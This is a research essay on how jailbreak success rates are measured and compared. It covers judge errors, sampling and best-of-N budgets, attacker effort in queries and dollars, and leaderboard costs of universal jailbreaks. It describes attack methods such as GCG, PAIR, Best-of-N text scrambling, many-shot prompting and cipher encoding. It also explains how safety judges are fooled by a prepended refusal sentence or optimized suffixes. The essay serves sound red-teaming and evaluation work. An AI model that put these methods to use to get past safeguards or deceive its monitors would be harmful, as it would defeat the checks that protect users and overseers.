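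In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, left the success rate for a single reply at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but it increased the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. More randomness made many prompts less likely to work, but it gave others that had almost never worked a small chance, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

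### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues use this result in a broader argument about what success rates can show. They note that someone who reports that one jailbreak scored 65% and another 40% usually wants to conclude that the first is better in general, beyond the prompts tested, much as a clinical trial is meant to tell doctors about future patients. The measured rates are therefore estimates of how often each jailbreak would succeed more broadly.

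Chouldechova and colleagues define this quantity by a criterion $s$ for what truly counts as undesirable behaviour, a distribution of goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for combining attempts, such as one try or the best of $k$. Changing any of these changes the quantity.

They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable under two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying quantities would support the conclusion being drawn. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own quantity, which requires representative goals and a judge that agrees closely enough with $s$.

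Several published comparisons fail the coherence condition. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies a model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient attack GCG. Their method drew 392 replies per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single reply from its final suffix. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the result doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would have counted the best of 392 suffixes from GCG's own search.

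In a large 2024 comparison, Junjie Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but tried each unmodified request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, and many of the others below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so small differences between their results mean little, but repeating the unmodified requests was a much stronger baseline than trying them once.

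Chu and colleagues' prompts also failed the validity condition. One "harmful" request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category. A high success rate on such prompts may show only that the model answers reasonable questions. *ClearHarm*, a dataset from FAR.AI, avoids this problem by using only requests that serve offensive purposes, in areas such as biological weapons and malicious code. This makes the test narrower, since many real attackers ask for information that also has legitimate uses.

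None of this undermines red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists. Comparisons between unlike tests can also still be useful if the gap in results is too large for any plausible difference in method to explain. But readers can check whether the gap is that large only if testers say how they combined attempts, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave this unclear.

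### How judges go wrong

Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock phrase of refusal. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark with its own automatic grader, partly corrected this method. It showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but its reply had little real content (Gao, 2026, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*). Most researchers now use a trained classifier or a general language model as the judge, but these judges also make mistakes.

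Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it counts attacks as successful more readily on one model than on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a GPT-based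 judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. People labeled about 45% of the replies harmful. Precision is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the same as the true positive rate (TPR). The last column follows from Gao's other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies it would call harmful |
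|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

A developer could report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same replies. The three general models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges may well do better.

Gao also found that adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer made the general models reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The added sentence almost never changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict, but a short GCG search using the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. These errors make a model look safer than it is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that long optimized suffixes can also push scores up. They found that a judge's resistance depended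 heavily on both the model and its instructions.

The HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time on Gao's replies, but it did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 paper by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues. They collected replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, had people label more than 6,000 of them, and tested four judges on a balanced subset. On average, the judges were right little more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified harmful requests.

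Judges may still be useful on ordinary transcripts despite that result. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their labellers also counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about the definition of harm. But a reported success rate counts only the replies that one judge has flagged, and the other judges were little help on those.

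### Why search makes judge errors worse

A judge's positive verdicts become less reliable as the target becomes safer. For example, a judge might flag 95% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of replies are harmful, 96% of its positive verdicts are correct, but if 0.1% are harmful, only 9% are correct, because false alarms far outnumber real successes. A judge that worked well on older models may therefore report mostly false successes on a well-defended new one.

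Repeated attempts add to the problem, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. An attack called Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in Schwinn and colleagues' tests, and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. If the judge's errors were independent, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would make 10,000 tries appear to succeed on practically every goal. The errors probably cluster on particular goals, which would reduce the number of false successes. In the case that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

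An optimizer can raise an attack's score either by making the response more harmful or by increasing the judge's error. When a model refuses firmly, increasing the error may be easier. Schwinn and colleagues found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as several attacks progressed. They tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this applies to stronger attackers and targets.

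### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is for people to read the replies behind the reported successes. They also need to read a sample of the apparent failures, since checking only the successes can't reveal what the judge missed. With human labels for each combination of model and attack, a tester can estimate both error rates and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

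Gao proposes the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier, bringing its 53% down to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B it leaves the rate at about 8%, because that judge mainly errs by missing real harm, as Gao acknowledges. Precision also changes with the share of harmful replies, so precision measured on one dataset can't correct results from another.

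A less demanding safeguard is to use one judge to guide the search and a different, held-out judge to score the results. This exposes attacks that exploit a quirk of the first judge, but it fails when both judges make the same mistake. Schwinn and colleagues found that shared mistakes were common. On replies where all the other judges were wrong, one held-out judge was right only 17% of the time. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

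People make mistakes too. Gao asked two annotators to review 80 harmful replies that had fooled a judge, and in two cases the opening refusal that fooled the judge also misled an annotator. Clear grading rules help, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes a procedure for applying them. Graders rate the request before they see the reply, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. They score each conversation as a whole, so an attacker who gets a working tool in three harmless-looking pieces is still counted as getting it. When the model works as a coding agent, cybersecurity experts judge whether what it built is dangerous.

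### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

A jailbroken model may comply and still give bad answers. Few people are qualified to grade instructions for a weapon, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy with questions that have known answers. The researchers trained or instructed models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training to trigger refusals, rewording school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs.

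Their measure compares accuracy among the questions that a jailbroken model answers with the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

The tax on accuracy varied widely, and a high success rate did not reliably go with a low tax. Under PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, Llama 3.1 70B lost about 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an AI complying, had little effect on accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR got an answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

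An attacker cares about both the success rate and the jailbreak tax. The share of the original model's correct answers that an attacker gets is the success rate multiplied by $(1-\text{JTax})$. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time with a tax of 26% yields 73% of those answers, while one that succeeds 80% of the time with a tax of 2% yields 78%. Ranking by success rate alone would put the less useful attack first.

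Nikolić and colleagues found no reduction in the jailbreak tax as Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but Zhu and colleagues found that it clearly fell across newer Claude models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks of science questions and used the best of ten phrasings of each question, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models lose less accuracy partly because they can decode ciphers that weaker models can't. This may also be why the two studies disagree, since Nikolić and colleagues didn't use ciphers.

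The BPJ attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. Prefixes that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy further, so a defender can't count on stronger attacks producing worse answers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that an attack will greatly reduce accuracy when they argue that a model is safe.

Jailbreaks still reduce model performance on some kinds of work. Performance fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on factual recall, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Multiple-choice science questions may therefore understate how much a jailbreak reduces performance on a long project. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report both how easily attackers can bypass their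 safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

### Alternatives to the average

One alternative is to report the success rate for the most vulnerable goal, $\max_g p_g$, which is closer to a worst case. But the highest observed rate tends to be an overestimate, because it is partly due to chance. If a test makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and every attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one goal will show a success rate of 6% or more. Re-estimating the worst goal's rate from new attempts would correct this.

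The worst-case defender success rate in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 instead looks at the worst outcome over repeated attempts. The attacks are multi-turn jailbreaks from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and a grader scores how much each reply would help someone do harm. The card gives no formula, but if each reply simply passes or fails, the natural reading is

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\min_{j\le k}\,(1-z_{g,j}) = 1-\text{ASR@}k.$$

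More attempts can only lower the score, and a single false alarm is enough to fail a goal. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model would pass only 37% of goals after 100 attempts. OpenAI notes that when the attacker has many attempts, both the model and the grader must withstand every attack. It expects more variance in this setting and calls the results directional rather than definitive.

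Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model, which is ASR@$k$ with $k=1$. In November 2026, the rates for biological misuse were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These aren't comparable with the rates from Gray Swan's public contest, because the contest counts every user message as an attempt, while the benchmark also includes attacks that take several messages.

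A one-attempt success rate is easy to understand and keeps the judge's false alarms from accumulating over repeated attempts, but it doesn't show how often repeated attacks would succeed. If every goal had the same 2.9% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would achieve 77% of the goals at least once. The figure would stay at 2.9% if attacks always succeeded on the same 2.9% of goals and never on the rest. Success rates for each goal would show where a model falls between these extremes, though not the resources each attempt requires.

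## How much effort the attacker is allowed

A model can appear safe if testers stop early. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 159 harmful requests. The model complied with 0.6% of them when researchers asked each one once, 41% when they tried 100 randomly altered copies of each, and 78% when they tried 10,000.

A worst-case estimate therefore needs a budget. Let $S_a(B)$ be the probability that attack method $a$ succeeds when the attacker can spend $B$. The worst case at that budget is

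$$W(B) = \sup_a S_a(B).$$

$W(B)$ can't fall as the attacker's budget $B$ grows, because the attacker can always leave part of it unused. Nearly every model fails if $B$ is unlimited, so a tester who wants to tell two models apart has to set a limit.

Computer security has long used a "work factor", the effort an attacker needs to break a system. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) call for the same measure for language models. They give a hypothetical example in which two models are asked for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times the effort.

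### Units of effort

No single unit covers every attacker.

| Unit | Threat it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | An outsider attacking a hosted model that limits or monitors traffic | Large differences in cost between queries |
| Floating-point operations | Someone with the model's weights and their own hardware | Human skill and labour |
| Dollars | Criminals or small groups who rent what they need | Tools the attacker already has |
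| Expert hours | Skilled people inventing an attack by hand | Differences in skill and earlier practice |
| Access | Insiders, application builders, anyone who can download the weights | How much the attacker spends once inside |
| Banned accounts | Repeated misuse of a service that investigates its users | How cheaply attackers can replace accounts |

The attacker's access to the model affects every measure of the effort an attack takes. The AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes of expert time to find a strong universal jailbreak for a model with open weights, and five hours for a well-defended closed one.

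Bans may be what stops a long search in practice, but few tests count banned accounts. A test run from an account that can't be banned doesn't measure this limit on the attacker. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, accounts that pass a threshold for cyber risk can go to automated or human review, after which the company may restrict, suspend or ban them. Businesses that build on the model can also label their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of a whole application. If each account lasted for 200 suspicious queries, a search of 10,000 queries would use up 50 accounts.

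### A worked conversion

Running a language model on some text takes about two floating-point operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter per token. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, one forward pass costs

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL.$$

A typical run of the gradient attack GCG takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidate suffixes at each. With prompts of 100 tokens and a model of 7 billion parameters, the total is

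$$500 \times 512 \times 2 \times (7\times 10^{9}) \times 100 \approx 3.6\times 10^{17}\ \text{operations}.$$

An A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do at most about $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations per second at the usual precision. At half that speed the run takes roughly 40 minutes. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the attack costs about $1.30.

The estimate leaves out some small amounts of computation. Computing the gradient adds the equivalent of about three forward passes to the 512 in each step, or 0.6%. Generating a reply at every step and having an 8-billion-parameter model judge it would add around 5%, at the text lengths Ehghaghi and colleagues report. An attacker can also reduce the total by not recomputing the part of the prompt that stays the same.

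This estimate also leaves out most of what makes attacks expensive. The 40 minutes cover one run on one harmful request, and exclude restarts, tuning and pay for the person who set it up. The resulting suffix may not work on any other model. The search also takes 256,000 queries, which nobody else sees on the attacker's own hardware but which a company hosting the model would almost certainly notice. An attack that costs about a dollar in computation may therefore be infeasible for someone who has to send every attempt through a monitored service.

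### Success as a curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests an attack has broken against the average computation spent per request so far. They also report the computation at which an attack first breaks half the requests. They tested ten small open models, allowing each attack up to ten steps. Against Qwen2.5 3B, an attacker model that keeps rewriting its prompt (PAIR) and a program that picks from eight stock jailbreak templates both broke about 97% of requests. But PAIR needed 34 trillion operations to break half the requests, while the template program needed 13 trillion.

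Counting operations can also exaggerate how robust larger models are. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half the requests on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion version. Most of that increase comes from the model's size, because the larger version has about 14 times as many parameters and each step therefore takes about 14 times as much computation, however robust the model is.

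Each curve also describes only one attack. Extra safety training of Qwen3 4B reduced PAIR's success within ten steps from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only one of these attacks could have concluded that the training worked or that it backfired, depending on which one they chose. Ten steps is a fiftieth of the usual number for GCG, so its results here are weak evidence of how it would perform with a full budget.

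The best-known curve is for Best-of-N jailbreaking, the method behind the Claude figures above. The program scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and swaps characters, sends the altered request, and repeats until a reply counts as harmful or it has made $N$ attempts. It needs no gradients and no attacker model. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand. Across many models, and for requests given as images or speech as well as text, the success rate roughly followed

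$$-\log \text{ASR}(N) = aN^{-b}.$$

The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so making 100 times as many attempts divides the left-hand side by 3.6. If the same law held up to a million attempts, the attack would break 93% of requests. Early attempts are the best value. Against GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost $9 and broke half the requests.

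Such a law would let a tester estimate what an attacker with more attempts could do. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates, which made those models look safer than they were.

### When extrapolation fails

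The power law is surprising at first, because repeated attempts at a single request don't behave this way. If each attempt works with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ fail is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$, which shrinks exponentially. The slower curve appears when a test averages over requests of different difficulty. The easy ones break early, and the attacker is left with the hard ones. Suppose that near zero the density of $p$ across requests looks like $c\,p^{\beta-1}$. Then the share of requests still unbroken is approximately

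$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx \int_0^{\infty} c\,p^{\beta-1}e^{-pN}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(\beta)\,N^{-\beta}.$$

When the success rate is close to 1, $-\log\text{ASR}$ is nearly equal to $1-\text{ASR}$, so this is the same law with $b=\beta$.

The derivation also shows that a forecast has to assume how many requests are very hard to break. After $N$ attempts, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with $p$ around $1/N$ or lower. A tester who has made 1,000 attempts per request knows little about how many requests break once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast depends on that number. If some requests never break, the curve levels off below 100% and the forecast is too high. If every request has a $p$ above some minimum, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially and the forecast is too low. Any forecast of failures too rare to observe has a similar problem.

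*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law for Best-of-N, even within the range people have tested. It attributes other researchers' finding that success speeds up to an exponential rate at large $N$ to the limited size of the datasets. That is plausible, since a set of 159 requests always has a hardest one, and once only a few requests are left, the overall success rate follows the exponential behaviour of individual requests.

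More attempts help only if they differ. A model that always picks its most likely next word will give the same refusal to the same prompt 10,000 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variety has to come from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defences. It proposes checking for variety by dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of attempts. In its main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

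Curves can flatten for reasons unrelated to the model. In Hughes and colleagues' runs, the program stopped working on a request as soon as the automatic grader marked a response as a success. If a person later overruled the grader, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack never resumed. This made a few models appear to reach a limit.

The largest forecasting errors probably come from attackers who change their method. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of an AI complying with harmful requests before the altered prompt, the number of attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from about 6,000 to 274. No one could have predicted that drop from the original curve. Defenders can also change the outcome by patching the weakness or banning the attacker partway through.

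### Optimizing or sampling

An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on improving a prompt or on drawing more replies to the prompt they have. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as a problem of allocation. The attacker chooses the number of optimization steps $T$ and the number of replies $n_t$ to draw after each step, so as to

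$$\text{maximize } H(T,n)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\text{opt}} + n_t\,C_t^{\text{sample}}\right)\le B,$$

where $H$ is the harm score of the worst reply found.

Standard attacks use far more computation to optimize the prompt than to sample replies. GCG normally samples one reply at the very end, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation. A single GCG step takes as much computation as sampling 92 additional replies of 256 tokens. When Beyer and colleagues moved computation from optimizing to sampling, some attacks achieved the same success with about a hundredth of the computation. With equal computation, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points. Attackers matched the harm from the standard attacks with the least computation when they sampled 100 to 200 replies.

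Sampling does so well partly because many optimization steps achieve little. Beyer and colleagues sampled replies to the prompts from each stage of optimization and found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on its first prompt. Even GCG mainly made refusals rarer, and further optimization did not make the model's answers more harmful once it had stopped refusing.

Sampling alone was less effective than sampling after optimization. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 1,000 replies to unmodified requests succeeded on 65% of them, while running 250 steps of GCG and then sampling 50 replies succeeded on 79%.

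The number of replies an attacker can sample per request can change which model looks safer. After 250 GCG steps, one sampled reply per request gave a success rate of 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, the rates were 87% and 79%. The ranking reversed because Gemma refused more often but was more likely to produce an occasional very harmful reply.

The tests used open models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the size of the gains is uncertain because an automatic judge's false alarms add up over many replies. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who reports a worst case at a stated budget, because another attacker may achieve much more with the same budget.

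### Attackers weaker than their targets

Skill affects how much an attacker can achieve with a given amount of effort. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models, using four methods that imitate human persuasion, such as role-play and gradual escalation. To keep the attackers from refusing to take part, they first trained them on about 1,500 harmful examples. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful behaviours.

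They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. If $c_a$ and $c_t$ are the scores of attacker and target, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{c_a}{1-c_a} - \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t},$$

and for each target they fitted a straight line between $\delta$ and the log-odds of success. In terms of the success rate itself, this is an S-shaped curve. An attacker that matched or exceeded its target usually did well, and success dropped quickly once the target was ahead. Four early Llama models held up much better than their scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety training. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and mathematics.

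Panfilov and colleagues infer that human red-teamers, whose ability is fixed, will become less effective as models improve. The AI Security Institute's data give little support for this so far. The Institute compared how often human-written attacks from a public contest succeeded against each model with that model's score on a science test. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The Institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters far more. Both findings can be true, since a persuasive model may struggle to fool a more capable one while a person with an unusual trick still succeeds.

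Attackers trained by reinforcement learning could weaken the relationship further. Training can make a model much better at attacking without raising its score on a general test, so $\delta$ would not change. Testing this properly would require training a weak model to attack a much stronger one. GPT-Red's success doesn't show whether that would work, because OpenAI built it from a model as strong as GPT-5.5. An attacker may need no ability at all, since Best-of-N got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests by scrambling their text at random. The capability gap probably limits persuasion much more than it limits brute search.

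### What testers have measured

The most quoted measure of progress is a 40-fold rise in the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, which worked on 98% of requests. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours of expert work and a new, complex attack, which worked on 89%.

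This comparison covers only two models, with one successful attack on each, in the domain that companies defend most heavily. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public weakness, so part of the rise is the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. That difference is real for an attacker, because there was no longer a public attack to copy. Not all companies improved at the same rate. In another comparison from the same report, two recent models from different providers differed more than tenfold in the time needed for a biological jailbreak, and the weaker one took 30 minutes.

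The Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, released in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before that change. It also doesn't show a decline from seven hours, because the domain and the safeguards were different.

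FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas, fake documents and text encodings, mostly from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and ran only the promising attacks on larger sets. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

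In July 2026, the random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Total spending divided by the number found was $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The red-teamer did far better. Of its 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tests each candidate on $K_1 = 8$ requests, then runs the survivors on $K = 103$, and stops when one passes:

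$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\left[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\right]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average effort per attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the first stage, $|V|$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both stages. The factor $r$ is at least 1 and increases the effort when successful attacks are near-copies of each other.

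| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The statement that both models broke for under $300 is true of the average cost, but not of this estimate for Gemini. The choice of measure matters even more within a domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber misuse as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains that broke. An attacker who skipped the first stage and ran the full test on every candidate would pay $719 to $954 for Grok. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

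The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit for cases where the search found nothing. It is identical for Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok in biology, so it doesn't show which is stronger. It also applies only to an attacker drawing from this pool of fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt to the target's replies, although they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They judged methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on safety classifiers that AI Security Institute researchers published in February 2026, affordable for a few prompts but too expensive for a sweep this large. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in this pool, although the Institute's testers had already jailbroken it.

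The dollar figures omit the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts, and the tests did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. The judge missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. These limitations probably don't explain the difference between finding dozens of universal jailbreaks and finding none.

### Choosing a budget

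One approach is to give the tester the same resources as the expected attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues favour realistic budgets because, they argue, attackers choose methods by their return, and a defence succeeds if it makes an attack take more resources than it is worth. That reasoning suits fraud, where the likely takings limit what a criminal will spend, but it suits terrorism badly because the attacker isn't trying to make a profit. It also overlooks reuse. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one, but a novice could copy it in minutes. For universal jailbreaks, the relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable person willing to share the result.

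A safety margin allows for attackers who are better than expected, or who become so after release. The evidence suggests that small margins are not enough. In the best case, Beyer and colleagues made existing attacks about 100 times more efficient just by drawing more replies, which would erase a tenfold margin even if the model stayed the same. Candidates from FAR.AI's red-teamer were 12 times as likely as those from random search to be universal jailbreaks on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Panfilov and colleagues point out that new open models also give attackers better tools against systems already in use. A margin should therefore reflect how much attacks are likely to improve while the model remains available.

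Testers can also search as much as their budget allows, as OpenAI did when it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, enough for about a million of the 40-minute runs above. More searching helps testers find weaknesses to fix, but this rule is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that searches less will find less and look safer. A small outside group's budget may also be well below what a serious attacker would spend.

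The most defensible choice is to set the budget at the attacker's likely means plus a generous margin, then keep searching past it for as long as money allows and publish the full curve of attack success against spending. A model that breaks at $11,000 is much less robust than one that still holds at $100,000, though both would pass a test at $10,000. The tester should choose the budget before the search begins, since anyone who has seen the curve can pick a budget just below the point where attacks start to succeed.

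## Static benchmarks compared with adaptive attacks

A static benchmark usually tries each prompt once, so the attacker has no chance to learn about the target. Most published success rates for prompt injection still come from fixed prompt sets, according to *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for AI agents. Fixed sets have advantages, but they can miss most of the failures an adaptive attacker would find.

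### What fixed test sets do well

Testing a model on a fixed set of 500 prompts takes only 500 calls to it, plus the work of judging the replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used about 26,000 calls to test three models with attackers that learn from each reply.

Static benchmarks make comparisons easy to repeat. For example, *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) pairs scenarios from ten areas of customer service with five families of injected messages, and scores only the model's first reply. Every model faces the same messages, so an attacker's luck against one model can't skew the comparison. A developer can rerun the same prompts after an update and see which requests the model used to refuse but now answers.

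Fixed tests suit harms that are common and need no skilled attacker. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, propose weighting each result by how often people make that kind of request:

$$\text{exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large set of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of queries and sexual requests about 5.9%. Multiplying the share of requests answered by their share of queries gives an estimate of one answered self-harm request in about 90,000 queries, and one answered sexual request in about 110. The review prints a much lower exposure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the figures it uses. An attack search can't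 supply such an estimate, because it ignores how common its inputs are.

Identical prompts don't guarantee a fair ranking. *RefusalBench* (2026) scored models on how well their refusals separated dangerous biology requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but barely distinguished the two kinds of request.

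Two older test sets shaped much of this work. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench with the GCG attack in 2023. AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions and a similar number of harmful strings. They generated these by giving a few examples to a language model without safety training. Many of the instructions are near-copies of each other, but researchers still use them. *Activation Surgery* (2026), for example, uses them to test a new attack. In 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, a more varied set of 510 harmful behaviours, some involving copyrighted text or images. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and trained the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies.

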